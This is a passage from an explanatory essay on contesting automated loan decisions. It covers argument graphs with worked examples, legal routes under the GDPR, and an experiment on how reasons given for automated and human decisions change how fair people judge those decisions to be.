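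### Attacking an argument

Unlike most counterfactual explanations, an argument graph has a place for new evidence. At Tomas's second bank, the argument that his contract ends in two months weakened the one about his steady income. He can attack it with "my employer renews it every year", and the result then depends on how strong that reply is:

| Strength of Tomas's reply | Contract argument | Income argument | Grant the loan | Decision |
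|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet made | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | refuse |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.48 | refuse |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.52 | lend |

Tomas can see which argument he has to answer and that his reply needs a strength above 0.5. From a "what if" about a permanent contract, he would have learned that he should find a different job, but he can use the graph to dispute that his current job is a problem.

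But someone has to score his reply. If the bank gives it 0.4, the bank can say that it considered his objection, recalculated everything correctly and still refuses. Tomas would then have to dispute the score, and the graph contains no reasons for the score.

For disputes like this, Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer built Algocate, a tool that produces evidence for and against a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues consider it hard to use in practice, because someone first has to write down all the norms behind the decisions in logical form and rank the arguments by strength. A language model could do some of this work, but someone would then have to check its scores for the arguments too.

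### Who has to accept the correction?

Recalculating the graph doesn't change the decision unless the bank has to follow the result. Nora's legal rights are strongest when the bank has made a factual error. Under Article 16 of the GDPR, she can demand that the bank correct its record, and she can go to court if it doesn't. None of the rights described here entitles her to the loan. If the corrected application scores 10, the bank would have to break its own rule to refuse her again, which would be awkward but not necessarily unlawful.

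Tomas is in a weaker position because he disputes a judgment. He can have an officer review his case, but the officer may agree with the system. State and colleagues point out that neither the GDPR nor the official guidelines on it set out what a right to contest involves in practice. The law does not specify how strong Tomas's evidence has to be or who should score his reply.

Freiesleben and colleagues expect people to settle most such disputes by negotiation. This assumes the bank wants to lend to anyone who will repay, so a good argument from Tomas helps both sides. That shared interest is plausible when he has clear proof and the loan is large enough to be worth an officer's time. They acknowledge that interests often conflict, and leave open who should then provide the evidence and who should mediate.

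CK's case shows how slow the legal route can be, and few people would follow it over a contract costing €10 a month. She won in 2019, but more than five years later the Court of Justice was still clarifying what the company had to tell her, and the case then went back to the court in Vienna. These proceedings were only about the explanation, and she would still have had to use it to challenge the assessment itself.

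An outside body, such as an ombudsman, could decide such disputes faster if its rulings were binding. A bank could also promise in advance to rerun every corrected application and accept the result. Nora would then only have to prove that she paid on time.

### Feeling fairly treated

Another reason for institutions to explain their decisions is that people then find the decisions fairer. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested this with 4,250 people, chosen to match the German population in age, gender and education. Participants read about a refugee who wanted to move to a centre nearer his sister, a mother looking for a bilingual daycare place, and a student applying for a master's programme. For each case, they saw the authority's decision, which either carried an official's signature or stated that a computer had decided alone.

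Some people saw only the decision. Others also read an empty reason (the authority had followed the "applicable regulations"), a general rule, or the rule with a reason specific to the case. The specific reason was either causal or counterfactual. In the mother's case, the causal reason was that the centres she had chosen had no free places, and the counterfactual reason was that she could have got an offer by considering centres further away.

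Everyone rated how fair the decision and the procedure were on a seven-point scale. Without reasons, people rated automated decisions 0.58 points lower than human ones. Every type of reason raised the ratings:

| Reason given | Rise for human decisions | Rise for automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Empty reason | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Rule and counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 |
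| Rule and cause | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Specific reasons helped automated decisions more and reduced the gap to about 0.2 points. Henning and Langenbach report that the gap effectively closed for the refugee and the student, where it was no longer statistically significant. It was under 0.1 for the student but still about 0.2 for the refugee, so "narrowed" would be more accurate for the refugee. Overall, people found causal and counterfactual reasons about equally fair.

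These ratings are not evidence that the decisions were correct. People judged the same outcomes with different reasons attached, and even an empty reason made the outcomes seem fairer, though it gave participants no way to check whether the authority had applied its rules properly. They would presumably have rated a mistaken refusal just as highly if it came with an equally good letter.

Public authorities benefit from seeming fair, because people are more willing to accept and comply with decisions they consider fair. But acceptance is only desirable if the decision is right. The experiment did not measure whether people would challenge the decisions, and its participants were judging other people's cases. If reasons have the same effect on people whose own cases are being decided, a clear and polite letter about the €14,000 she could have borrowed might satisfy Nora enough that she never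 compares the bank's record of her payments with her own.
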